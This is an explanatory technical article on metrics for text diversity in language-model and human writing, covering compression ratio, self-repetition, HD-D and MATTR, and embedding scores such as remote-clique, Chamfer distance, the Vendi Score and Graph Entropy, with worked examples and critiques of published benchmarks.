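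Cutting the texts hides all repetition after the cut, such as stock endings. It also lets a single very short summary set the length for every other text about that article. If 2.76 is again roughly log(L − 2), the CNN texts average only about 18 words after the cut, which is a third of a reference summary and 4% of an article. Anyone who adds a new model with shorter summaries has to recompute the scores of all the others, which is impossible without their outputs.

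A fixed length, such as the 100 words Tang and colleagues chose, avoids the last problem because researchers can add a method to the comparison later without changing the earlier scores.

### When the cut changes the ranking

Cutting the texts also limits the comparison to their openings, which may be more uniform than the rest. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* covers five datasets of instructions used to train models. People wrote the instructions in Dolly, and a language model generated Unnatural Instructions with almost no human work. For the second set of scores, the researchers reduced every dataset to the size of the smallest and cut the instructions to equal length.

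| Dataset | CR | CR-POS | Self-repetition | CR, cut | CR-POS, cut | Self-repetition, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | 4.191 | 7.278 | 9.868 | 6.036 | 8.421 | 5.595 |
| Alpaca | 3.119 | 6.610 | 3.105 | 3.301 | 6.044 | 2.020 |
| Open Assistant | 2.886 | 6.731 | 3.969 | 2.370 | 5.402 | 1.741 |
| Dolly | 2.578 | 6.214 | 2.935 | 2.832 | 5.504 | 2.235 |

(The fifth dataset, Super-NaturalInstructions, has a CR of 2.675 in full. Two columns of its shortened scores appear to be swapped, so they are unusable.)

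Unnatural Instructions is the most repetitive by every score, both before and after the cut. The order of the others is less stable. Dolly has the lowest CR on the full data, but Open Assistant has the lowest of these four after the cut. The paper calls Open Assistant remarkably diverse on all scores, which fits only the shortened data.

Three of the four CRs rise after the cut, probably because many instructions start with a formula such as "Write a" or "What is", which makes up a larger part of a short excerpt. A developer who wants to know whether the tasks themselves vary would learn more from the full instructions.

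### Other ways to control for length

Fixed-size blocks are one alternative, but they don't make the individual texts equally long. A block of 5,000 words holds about 96 of the CNN reference summaries but only 11 articles, so a block of articles still covers fewer subjects and looks more repetitive.

Another option is to sample a fixed-length passage from a random position in each text. Stock endings can then appear in the sample, but a closing paragraph that repeats the introduction usually goes unnoticed.

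Researchers can also select texts of similar length. This keeps them whole, but the selected texts may not be typical of the system's output.

For single words, HD-D avoids cutting the text by calculating how many different words a random sample would contain on average. According to Bestgen, Muller proposed a similar index in 1964. If a word occurs f times among N tokens, the probability that it appears in a sample of n tokens is 1 − C(N − f, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The three lines about the town, the forest and the harbour have 18 tokens. In a sample of six, each of the five words that occur three times appears with probability 0.73, and each of the three place words with probability 0.33. The sample therefore contains 4.65 different words on average, so HD-D is 4.65/6, or 0.78, compared with a MATTR of 1.00 for a window of six.

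In three collections of essays and monologues by language learners, *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* found that indices which reduce all texts to a common length remove the effect of text length, but that their results depend on the length chosen. Repeating the calculation with several common lengths shows whether a ranking depends on that choice.

### Separating human text from model text

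*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* treats a score as more useful if it rates model-written text as less diverse than human-written text. To allow for length, the paper highlights a model's score only if at least one human source has longer texts and still scores as more diverse. It reports that CR-POS shows the most differences on CNN, while MATTR and BERTScore show none.

Applying this rule to the published numbers gives a different picture. With six models on two collections, each score could pick out a model up to 12 times:

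| Score | Times it picks out a model |
|---|---|
| HD-D | 12 |
| CR-POS | 10 |
| MATTR | 10 |
| ROUGE-L homogenization | 9 |
| CR | 6 |
| Self-BLEU | 6 |
| BERTScore homogenization | 4 |
| n-gram diversity | 3 |
| Self-repetition | 0 |

The differences in BERTScore's four cases are 0.006 or less, so the paper is right that BERTScore hardly separates the two groups. But MATTR does as well as CR-POS, and HD-D does better. MATTR and HD-D both use a fixed sample size, which helps under this rule because a score that falls with length makes the longer human text look repetitive and hides the difference between the groups. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences in any of the scores are weak evidence.

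The rule also assumes that people write more varied text, which isn't always true of vocabulary. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the 120 model texts had a higher MATTR than the 240 human texts (43.0 against 38.5 on that paper's scale), even though they were longer, averaging 466 words against 273. A low score doesn't show that a model wrote the text either. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared collections of about 8 million words each and found a higher share of distinct n-grams in the human ones at every length from one to four words. But Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, in which more than half of the 4-grams recur by design, had the lowest shares.

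Comparing people who wrote with and without a model avoids some of these problems. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, essays on the same topics averaged 375 words when people wrote alone, 372 with GPT-3 and 370 with InstructGPT. Their CRs were 2.901, 2.940 and 3.064. The three groups rank in the same order on CR-POS, self-repetition, Self-BLEU and even BERTScore. However, the essays people wrote alone have a higher CR than the summaries from any of the six models on CNN or XSUM, probably because ten essays on one topic share far more vocabulary than ten news summaries.

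### Newer models and longer texts

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes several of the same scores on whole books by ten newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 100 human books from Project Gutenberg. It concludes that the models and the human books have similar scores. But the average book lengths range from 20,500 to 88,100 words, and longer books tend to have higher self-repetition (rank correlation of 0.87 across the ten models).

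Only Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the human average of 88,000 words. Its books have a CR of 2.71, against 2.65 for the human ones, and an n-gram diversity of 2.06, against 2.14. Both scores suggest that Gemini's books are more repetitive. Their self-repetition score is lower (9.89 against 10.25), but the human set contains 100 books and Gemini's only 27. Each human book therefore has nearly four times as many others to match, which would add roughly 1.3 to its score. If the sets were the same size, Gemini's books would probably have the higher self-repetition score.

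*MultiGhostBench*, a follow-up by Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), has five models write books in six languages. In Italian, Spanish and German, every model's books have a higher Self-BLEU (0.011 to 0.029) than the human books (0.004), and the CR is higher in 13 of the 15 model-language pairs. N-gram diversity and self-repetition give mixed results. Some of the Self-BLEU gap may come from comparing many human authors with one model.

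In English, the models' n-gram diversity is between 1.29 and 1.65, against 2.14 for people, but the comparison isn't reliable because the human scores were evidently copied from another paper. All five are identical to those in *Who Wrote the Book?*, including a perplexity that the two papers computed with different language models. The same five models have CRs of 3.63 to 3.98 in Russian and 2.27 to 2.56 in Chinese, so the language affects CR far more than the choice of model does.

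Length also affects comparisons of single texts. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compressed each text separately, which measures repetition within a text but not between texts. Among continuations of 466 to 489 words, those by GPT-4o and Llama 3 models were on average more compressible than human ones. When the researchers added one sentence at a time, the difference appeared only after about 20 sentences. The models' texts then kept getting more compressible, while the human texts levelled off. Selection may explain some of this difference, because the later averages include only the longer texts, and a model stuck in a loop can produce a long text.

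Among short posts, the result was reversed, with AI agents' posts on the platform Moltbook slightly less compressible than people's posts on Reddit. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) also found machine text less compressible, with CRs of about 1.70 for machines and 1.85 for people. CRs below 2 are typical of short texts, and among texts that short, a modest difference in length could produce such a gap.

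### Which scores to report

Some of the nine scores are redundant. Across the nine sources in the CNN table, CR and n-gram diversity have a correlation of −0.95, so reporting both adds little. CR is also much faster to compute than the scores that compare texts in pairs.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends CR, CR-POS, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, always reported with the average text length. The web interface of the *diversity* package also displays BERTScore homogenization as recommended, although the paper found it of limited use.

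Self-BLEU's low correlation with CR, 0.02 on CNN and 0.01 on XSUM, depends on two models. Mistral and StableBeluga have Self-BLEU scores of 0.036 to 0.047, while every other source scores between 0 and 0.003. Without these two models, the correlation is 0.78 on CNN and 0.82 on XSUM, although rounding makes both figures rough. This weakens the case for Self-BLEU, which is that it correlates only weakly with the other scores. Self-BLEU may reflect a habit of Mistral and StableBeluga that CR does not, but two models are weak evidence that the scores measure different things in general.

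Correlations also can't show that any of the scores measures diversity. Two scores may agree because both respond to length, and a random number would be uncorrelated with all of them. The researchers collected no human judgements, so their results support CR as a replacement for n-gram diversity that takes little compute, but don't show that either is valid. Self-repetition matches log(L − 2), which is a good reason to report it only for texts of equal length. HD-D and MATTR deserve more attention than they get in the recommended set, at least for measuring vocabulary.

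Several scores can also miss the same change. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compared equal amounts of text from generations 0 and 9 of self-training, in which a model learns from its own output over several generations. With unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, distinct-2, distinct-3, the share of repeated 4-grams and Self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.024, and none moved in the same direction in all five runs.

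The vocabulary had nevertheless changed a great deal. The paper measured it with two quantities:

H₀ = log₂(number of different tokens)

H₂ = −log₂ Σp², where p is each token's share of the text.

The sum Σp² is the probability that two tokens drawn at random are the same. H₀ fell by 0.81 bits, so the later model's text had 43% fewer different tokens. H₂ rose by 0.94 bits, so the probability of a match fell by 48%, because the model spread its use of those tokens more evenly. At other temperatures, the n-gram scores and Self-BLEU showed a gain at some settings and a loss at others. The way the text was split also mattered. When the researchers computed Self-BLEU on fixed 50-token windows instead of lines, it fell in all five runs.

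## Measuring spread in embedding space: remote-clique and Chamfer distance

Word counts and gzip miss paraphrases. A good encoder places them close together, so a score based on embeddings can in principle detect a model that keeps expressing the same idea in new words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an encoder, and use the same one for every system in the comparison.
2. Run each text through the encoder to get one embedding per text.
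3. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of embeddings.
4. Summarise all the distances in one number.

Each text becomes a single point, so these scores only measure differences between texts. Repetition within one text doesn't by itself lower them.

Two common summaries are remote-clique, the mean distance over all pairs, and Chamfer distance, the mean distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. If d(i, j) is the distance between texts i and j in a set of n texts,

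remote-clique = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d(i, j), over all pairs with i < j

Chamfer distance = (1/n) × Σᵢ min d(i, j), where the minimum is over all j other than i.

Both scores have a minimum of 0, and higher values mean more diversity. A text's nearest neighbour can't be further away than the other texts are on average, so a set's Chamfer distance never exceeds its remote-clique score.

### Four texts at a time

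Suppose a set contains two copies each of two different texts that are a distance of 1 apart. Of the six pairs, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so remote-clique is 4/6, or 0.667. Every text has an exact copy, so the Chamfer distance is 0. Four texts that are all 0.667 apart have the same remote-clique, although none is a copy of another.

Suppose the texts in each pair are 0.3 apart instead of identical. Remote-clique is (2 × 0.3 + 4 × 1)/6, or 0.767, and the Chamfer distance is 0.3. Four texts that are all 0.3 apart also have a Chamfer distance of 0.3, although they cover a much smaller range.

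| Set of four texts | Remote-clique | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of duplicates, 1 apart | 0.667 | 0 |
| All 0.667 apart | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two pairs, 0.3 apart inside and 1 across | 0.767 | 0.3 |
| All 0.3 apart | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Remote-clique can't distinguish the sets in the top two rows, and Chamfer distance can't distinguish those in the bottom two. Remote-clique measures how widely the set is spread, while Chamfer distance measures how far each text is from the one most like it. Reporting both lets readers recognise a common pattern in model output, in which a few different ideas are each repeated many times with small changes. Such a set has a high remote-clique and a low Chamfer distance.

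### Why remote-clique misses clusters

With cosine distance, remote-clique depends on only one property of the set besides its size. Scale every embedding to length 1 and let m be the average of the scaled embeddings. Then

remote-clique = (n / (n − 1)) × (1 − |m|²),

where |m| is the length of m. For the points (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.8, 0.4) and |m|² is 0.8, so the formula gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the distance between them.

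Two sets of equal size with the same |m| therefore have the same remote-clique, regardless of how the texts are grouped. Both sets that score 0.667 have an |m|² of 0.5.

The formula also saves time. Comparing every pair of 10,000 texts means computing about 50 million distances, but averaging the embeddings takes one pass through the set. Chamfer distance has no equivalent formula, so a program has to find each text's nearest neighbour, which normally means comparing every pair.

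Remote-clique can also give a higher score to a less diverse arrangement. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) place 16 points in a unit square and use straight-line distance. Stacking four points on each corner gives a mean pairwise distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a layout that also covers the middle gives 0.71. Choosing texts to maximise this score may therefore produce duplicates at the extremes.

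### Where the names come from

The term "remote-clique" comes from research on picking k points from a larger collection so that some measure of their spread is as large as possible. In graph theory, a clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other, and the remote-clique version of the task measures spread as the sum of the distances between all pairs of chosen points. Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Morell (2018) use this definition in *Diversity Maximization in Doubling Metrics* and credit Chandra and Halldórsson with a thorough earlier study of such problems. Finding the best k points is computationally hard, but computing the sum for a given set is easy.

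When k is fixed, the sum and the mean favour the same points, so the choice between them matters only when comparing sets of different sizes. *Directed Diversity* (Cox, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and the documentation of max-div, a program for selecting diverse sets, use "remote-clique" for a mean. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other papers call the sum "Max Dispersion" or "DistSum".

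Even the mean has two versions. The formula that Cox and colleagues print divides by n² and includes each text's distance to itself, which is always 0. For the two pairs of duplicates, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.667. The difference shrinks as the set grows and is only 0.4% for 250 texts.

Chamfer distance was originally a way to compare two sets of points, such as two scans of the same object. The usual calculation adds the mean distance from each point in set A to the nearest point in set B and the mean distance from each point in B to the nearest point in A. The diversity version compares a set with itself, using the distance from each point to the nearest other point, because matching each point to itself would always give 0. A paper that reports the Chamfer distance between model output and human text is probably using the two-set version, where a low value means that the sets are similar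 but does not directly measure the diversity of either.

The one-set version has other names. Cox and colleagues mention "remote-pseudoforest", and Mironov and Prokhorenkova call the sum of the nearest-neighbour distances "SumBottleneck". Cox and colleagues define Chamfer distance as a mean, but the Chamfer values in their table of small example layouts are probably sums. The table gives one layout a Chamfer distance of 0.800 and a remote-clique of 0.258, a combination their formulas can't produce for any number of points.

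### Directed Diversity

Cox and colleagues wanted to stop crowd workers from submitting the same ideas. Their task was to write short messages that motivate people to exercise, and many workers who get only that instruction write much the same thing. The system they built, Directed Diversity, gives each worker a different phrase as inspiration:

1. Collect phrases of three to five words from health articles and fitness forums. After cleaning, 3,666 remained.
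2. Embed the phrases with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.
3. Group the phrases into as many clusters as there are prompts to hand out.
4. From each cluster, take the phrase that is furthest from everything outside the cluster.

The system can also steer workers away from ideas that others have already submitted by dropping any phrase too close to an existing message.

The main experiment had 250 participants, who each wrote five messages. One group saw no phrases. The others saw one or three phrases, chosen either at random or by Directed Diversity. A worker who saw "into a habit of sleep", for example, wrote about getting up early to exercise and sleeping better. The system didn't always help, and another worker found little use for "review findings should be".

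Participants found the selected phrases somewhat harder to understand than random ones and used less of their wording. They needed about 44 seconds without a phrase and about 22 seconds more with a single phrase, whether selected or random. Three selected phrases nevertheless made the messages more varied than unprompted ones, according to a combined measure that mostly reflects mean pairwise distance, while random phrases lowered that measure. Selected phrases also did better than random ones on another combined measure, which reflects Chamfer distance and how evenly the messages fill the embedding space.

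This evidence is partly circular, because the same encoder chose the phrases and scored the messages. Cox and colleagues therefore also had people judge the messages written with one phrase or none. The researchers sorted these messages into 239 categories, and those written with selected phrases covered more categories and included more unusual ones. Separate raters found the messages written with selected phrases the least repetitive, and found those written with random phrases as repetitive as those written without a phrase. Quality ratings didn't differ significantly between messages written with selected phrases and those written without a phrase.

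Cox and colleagues also report that mean pairwise distance was less sensitive to the prompts' effect than some other scores, and warn that a null result on one score doesn't prove that diversity stayed the same. In their pilot data, 500 messages written without prompts formed 124,750 pairs, half of which had a distance between 0.376 and 0.432. Two messages saying that exercise releases endorphins were only 0.171 apart, but such pairs are so rare that removing them would hardly change the mean, which may explain its lower sensitivity.

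(These are angular distances, based on the angle itself instead of its cosine, so they aren't comparable with cosine distances. The choice matters most for near-copies. Doubling a small angle doubles the angular distance but roughly quadruples the cosine distance.)

### Outliers and duplicates

The following table starts with 100 texts that are all 0.3 apart and shows what happens when some of them change.

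| Change to the 100 texts | Remote-clique | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| One text replaced by an outlier, 1 away from all others | 0.314 | 0.307 |
| Ten texts replaced by copies of ten others | 0.299 | 0.240 |
| Fifty different texts, each present twice | 0.297 | 0 |
| One text, present 100 times | 0 | 0 |

A single outlier has little effect on either score in a set of 100 texts. It changes remote-clique about twice as much as Chamfer distance, because it belongs to 2% of the pairs but is only 1% of the texts.

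Outliers matter more for Chamfer distance when most texts have a close neighbour. Suppose 98 of 100 texts form pairs that are 0.01 apart, and the remaining two are 0.8 from their nearest neighbours. The Chamfer distance is 0.026, and the two outliers account for more than 60% of it. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an extreme case with 16 points in a square. If 15 of them coincide and one lies slightly apart, the Chamfer distance is just above 0. If the points instead form eight pairs of duplicates spread over the square, it is exactly 0, so the set with 15 identical points scores higher. The median distance to the nearest neighbour is less sensitive to outliers, and a histogram of these distances shows how many texts have a near-copy.

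Duplicates affect the scores in the opposite way. Replacing ten of the 100 texts with copies of ten others lowers Chamfer distance by 20% but remote-clique by only 0.2%, because it creates just ten identical pairs out of 4,950. However, Chamfer distance reaches 0 once every text has a copy and can't fall further, so fifty texts that each appear twice get the same score as one text repeated a hundred times.

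### Larger samples

Remote-clique doesn't depend systematically on the number of texts. Any random subset has the same expected mean distance as the full set, so a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. (The version that divides by n² is slightly too low for small sets.)

Chamfer distance falls as the sample grows, even if the model behaves exactly as before, because every added text is another chance for the existing ones to find a closer neighbour. Imagine a model with 50 equally likely ideas. Two texts with the same idea are 0.1 apart, and two texts with different ideas are 0.6 apart. A text has no partner with the same idea with probability (49/50)^(n − 1), which gives these expected scores:

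| Number of texts | Remote-clique | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

With 10 texts, most ideas appear only once, so the Chamfer distance mainly reflects how different the ideas are. With 200 texts, nearly every text shares its idea with another, so the score reflects only how much the wording varies within an idea. Chamfer distances from 50 and 200 outputs therefore aren't comparable. As before, scoring random subsets of equal size fixes this.

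### Computing both scores in Python

The *diversity* package has a function for each score, `remote_clique` and `chamfer_dist`. Both take a list of texts and return a number based on cosine distance. They use the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by default, but the `model` argument can be set to any other encoder that the Sentence-Transformers library supports.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* bases these functions on work by Cox and colleagues, but the package uses a different encoder and measures cosine instead of angular distance, so its values aren't comparable with theirs. The paper doesn't test the two scores, since it leaves the analysis of semantic diversity to future work. In the benchmark by Su and colleagues, several other embedding scores did better than remote-clique.

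The documentation describes the result of `remote_clique` as an "average mean pairwise cosine distance", which leaves open whether the mean includes each text's distance to itself. Running `remote_clique` and `chamfer_dist` on two different texts answers the question. There is only one distance between the texts, so both functions should return the same number. If `remote_clique` returns half of what `chamfer_dist` does, its mean includes the self-distances, which are zero.

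A change of encoder can change both scores, so a report should always name the encoder.

### When the two scores pick different winners

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, report both distances, calling them mean pairwise distance and mean nearest-neighbour distance. They looked for the best way to get a varied pool of ideas from a model, testing GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on twelve prompts for short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses of everyday objects. Every pool contained 150 outputs, so the nearest-neighbour distances are comparable.

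Two of their methods did especially well. In one, the model proposes five broad directions for the task and then writes 30 outputs in each. In the other, the model writes 150 drafts without guidance, then writes 150 new outputs, each time given three of the drafts. Both methods also prompt the model for a response that stands out from others.

Compared with simply asking 150 times, the five directions increased mean pairwise distance the most, by 0.187 on average. Showing the model three drafts increased nearest-neighbour distance the most, by 0.093. Ibrahim and colleagues used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and found that their results held with two other encoders.

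The design of the methods probably explains this, although the paper doesn't test it. When 150 outputs are split evenly between five directions, about 81% of pairs combine outputs from different directions, so mean pairwise distance mostly reflects how far apart the directions are. But an output's nearest neighbour is usually one of the 29 others in the same direction, and nothing in the method keeps those apart. A model that sees actual drafts can avoid repeating them, which should reduce near-copies.

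How far the five directions lead on mean pairwise distance also depends on the model. For Claude, they increased the distance by 0.253, while the best method that shows the model drafts by others increased it by 0.208. For GPT-5.4, the two increases were nearly equal (0.172 and 0.171), but the five directions used 1.6 times as many tokens as the simple approach, while showing three drafts used 3.7 times as many.

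The better method depends on how people will use the pool. Someone who wants a few very different starting points benefits most from a high mean pairwise distance. Someone who has to read all 150 ideas will care more about near-copies, and so about each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour.

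## Other embedding scores, and a benchmark that ranks them

Remote-clique can't distinguish two pairs of duplicates from four evenly spaced texts, and Chamfer distance is 0 whenever every text in a set has a duplicate. Five other scores avoid at least one of these problems: the Vendi Score, minimum-spanning-tree dispersion, Graph Entropy, cluster inertia and DCScore. For all five, higher values mean more diversity.

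### The Vendi Score

Ecologists often report the effective number of species in a habitat. A forest with ten equally common tree species has an effective number of 10, which falls towards 1 as one species takes over. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted this idea to sets that nobody has sorted into species:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of texts, usually the cosine. Each text has a similarity of 1 to itself.
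2. Write the similarities in a table with n rows and n columns, and divide every entry by n.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ of this matrix, which are never negative and add up to 1.
4. Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0.

If a set consists of groups of identical texts, and different groups have perpendicular embeddings, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the texts, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. For example, with two groups of two texts each, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the Vendi Score is exp(ln 2) = 2.

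If four texts are all 0.667 apart, each pair has a similarity of 1/3. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is exp(0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 6) = 3.46. Remote-clique is 0.667 for both sets.

Friedman and Dieng also criticise average similarity because it responds less and less as diversity grows. In a large set with m equally common ideas whose embeddings are perpendicular, the mean pairwise distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 ideas to 20 raises it from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi Score doubles from 10 to 20. For this reason, *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) chose the Vendi Score to estimate how many distinct ideas a group of models produced.

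*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores with a parameter q. The usual version has q = 1, and higher values of q give less weight to rare items.

### Four more scores

Minimum-spanning-tree (MST) dispersion is the total length of the shortest network of links that joins all the texts. To build the network, a program goes through the pairs of texts from closest to most distant and links each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. For example, four texts might form two groups of two, with a distance of 0.3 within each group and 1 between texts in different groups. The program links the texts within each group (0.3 + 0.3) and then adds one link between the groups (1), for a total of 1.6. Like Chamfer distance, the total reflects near-copies, through the short links, but it also reflects the gaps between groups, through the long links.

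Graph Entropy measures how evenly each text's distances to the other texts are spread:

fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between texts i and j, and fᵢⱼ is its share of all the distances from text i. With two pairs of duplicates, each text has distances of 0, 1 and 1. The shares are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The sum over all four texts is 2.77.

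Cluster inertia uses K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into K groups, each around its own centre. The score is the sum of the squared straight-line distances from each embedding to its group's centre. K-means starts from random centres, so two runs can give slightly different results. The choice of K matters more, because the score drops to 0 once there are as many groups as different texts.

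Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treat every text as a class of its own. Their DCScore adds up the probabilities that a classifier based on similarity would put each text in its own class:

DCScore = Σᵢ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

where sᵢₖ is the similarity between texts i and k, and τ controls how sharply the classifier separates them. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as an effective number that runs from 1 to n. With cosine similarity, however, it only comes near n if τ is small. With τ = 1, four perpendicular texts score 1.90 and 10,000 perpendicular texts score 2.72. With τ = 0.1, the four score almost exactly 4. But in the paper's experiments, low values of τ weakened the score's correlation with the sampling temperature used to generate the texts, and sometimes made it negative.

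The following table gives all five scores for the four sets used earlier to compare remote-clique and Chamfer distance.

| Set of four texts | Vendi | MST dispersion | Graph Entropy | Cluster inertia, K = 2 | DCScore, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of duplicates, 1 apart | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.77 | 0 | 1.46 |
| All 0.667 apart | 3.46 | 2.00 | 4.39 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Two pairs, 0.3 apart inside and 1 across | 3.05 | 1.60 | 3.96 | 0.60 | 1.62 |
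| All 0.3 apart | 2.18 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.60 | 1.24 |

Graph Entropy is the same whether texts are all 0.667 apart or all 0.3 apart, because its formula uses only the shares. Four near-copies that are all 0.001 apart would also score 4.39. Cluster inertia is the same for the bottom two sets because it doesn't include the distance between the two groups.

### Scores that grow with the number of texts

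Su and colleagues warn that Graph Entropy and MST dispersion are sums, so they grow with the size of the set. Cluster inertia is also a sum over texts, and it grows with the size of the set if the number of clusters, K, stays the same.

The Vendi Score also tends to rise with sample size, although it is not a sum. How long it keeps rising depends on the similarity function. With cosine similarity, the score can't exceed the embedding's number of dimensions. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) found that the cosine version had nearly settled by 5,000 images with a 768-dimensional encoder. With a Gaussian similarity, which has no such limit, the score was still growing at 20,000 images. A typical comparison uses 50 or 150 answers, far fewer than either number.

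Dividing the Vendi Score by the number of texts doesn't make sets of different sizes comparable. Ten perpendicular ideas that each occur once would score 10/10 = 1, but the same ten ideas repeated so that each occurs ten times would score 10/100 = 0.1. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) also divides by the number of texts, but it always scores ten blocks of 16 tokens. Its average score over 200 random draws fell from 0.716 early in the simulations to 0.696 late in them, or from 7.2 effective blocks to 7.0.

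### Graph Entropy near its ceiling

A text's entropy is highest when it is equally far from all n − 1 others, in which case it equals ln(n − 1). Graph Entropy therefore can't exceed n ln(n − 1), which is 4.39 for four texts and 6,906.8 for a thousand. Real sets come very close to this limit. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a paper about a software package with 22 embedding scores, took 1,000 short texts at a time from a growing number of sources:

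| Sources | Vendi | Mean pairwise distance | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 0.812 | 6,898.4 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 0.917 | 6,897.5 |
| The same plus GitHub | 178.8 | 0.941 | 6,900.9 |
| The same plus YouTube | 202.7 | 0.952 | 6,902.2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the Vendi Score more than doubles, but Graph Entropy rises by less than 0.06%, from 6,898 to 6,902. It even falls slightly when the abstracts are added to the news. A reader who saw only the Graph Entropy values would reasonably conclude that nothing changed.

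The differences are easier to see as a shortfall per text, ln(n − 1) − (Graph Entropy / n), where lower means more diverse. The shortfalls for the four rows are 0.0084, 0.0093, 0.0059 and 0.0046. The shortfall also depends much less on set size than Graph Entropy does. For two equally common, perpendicular ideas, it is 0.68 with 100 texts and 0.69 with 10,000.

### Variety, balance and disparity

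Scores disagree partly because the word "diversity" covers several properties. In 2007 Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, combined definitions from ecology, economics and other fields into a framework with three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other.

Suppose a model writes 100 opening lines for stories, half about a town and half about a volcano. Variety would be higher if it also wrote about a divorce and a chess match. Balance would be lower if 90 of the lines were about the town. Disparity would be lower if the second subject were a village instead of a volcano. The table gives the scores for each case, assuming that lines on the same subject have identical embeddings and lines on different subjects have perpendicular ones, unless stated otherwise.

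| 100 opening lines | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi | MST dispersion | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two subjects, 50 lines each | 0.51 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 391 |
| More variety: four subjects, 25 lines each | 0.76 | 4.00 | 3.0 | 432 |
| Less balance: 90 lines and 10 lines | 0.18 | 1.38 | 1.0 | 252 |
| Less disparity: two subjects only 0.4 apart | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.4 | 391 |

MST dispersion doesn't respond to balance here, because copies add links of length 0. Graph Entropy doesn't respond to disparity between two subjects, because shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged. Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score respond to all three components, so a drop in either doesn't show whether the model produced fewer ideas, repeated one of them more often or produced ideas that are closer together.

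### EmbDivBench

In October 2026, Su and colleagues released EmbDivBench, a benchmark that tests how well embedding scores respond to each component. It covers 21 scores in four families, which are based on distances, geometry (such as volume), distributions (including the Vendi Score and DCScore), and graphs (MST dispersion and Graph Entropy).

For each component, the researchers built datasets of 10,000 items at five levels of diversity and kept the other two fixed. For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50. For balance, there are always 50 categories, but at the lowest level one of them holds half the items and four others share 30%. For disparity, the 50 categories come from 10 to 50 broader groups, and the researchers assume that categories from different groups are further apart.

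One version of the benchmark uses simulated points scattered at random around the centres of their categories. The other uses sentences from English Wikipedia, categorised by topic (such as anthropology) and grouped more broadly by domain (such as the humanities). The researchers encoded the sentences with MiniLM, a small model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether each score put the five levels in the right order, averaging the correlation over five random versions of each test. It is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. Swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect order lowers it to 0.9.

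Some sentences don't match their topic. "Prisons", for instance, includes a sentence about where the inventor of a metal detector studied. One of the researchers read 750 sentences and found that 17.9% didn't support their topic. Su and colleagues consider this harmless because the mismatch rate doesn't differ substantially between levels. In the variety test, the rate ranged from 12% to 28%, but with 50 sentences per level, much of that variation could be chance.

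On the Wikipedia sentences, Graph Entropy had the highest average over the three components, at 0.88, followed by cluster inertia at 0.85, Chamfer distance at 0.82 and the Vendi Score at 0.77. The average for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on the simulated points. Disparity was the hardest component to measure overall. A score based on the volume that the embeddings span ordered the simulated disparity levels perfectly but reached only 0.24 on the sentences. No score responded to one component alone.

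Su and colleagues draw these recommendations from the results:

| Aim | Recommended score |
|---|---|
| Variety | Chamfer distance or MST dispersion |
| Balance | Graph Entropy |
| Disparity | MST dispersion |
| No particular component | Graph Entropy, then the Vendi Score |

They advise against mean pairwise distance altogether. For disparity, Graph Entropy beat MST dispersion with MiniLM (0.80 against 0.68), but averaged over three encoders it came second (0.61 against 0.70). On 10,000 embeddings, the Vendi Score took about 3% as long as Graph Entropy.

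### How far the advice holds

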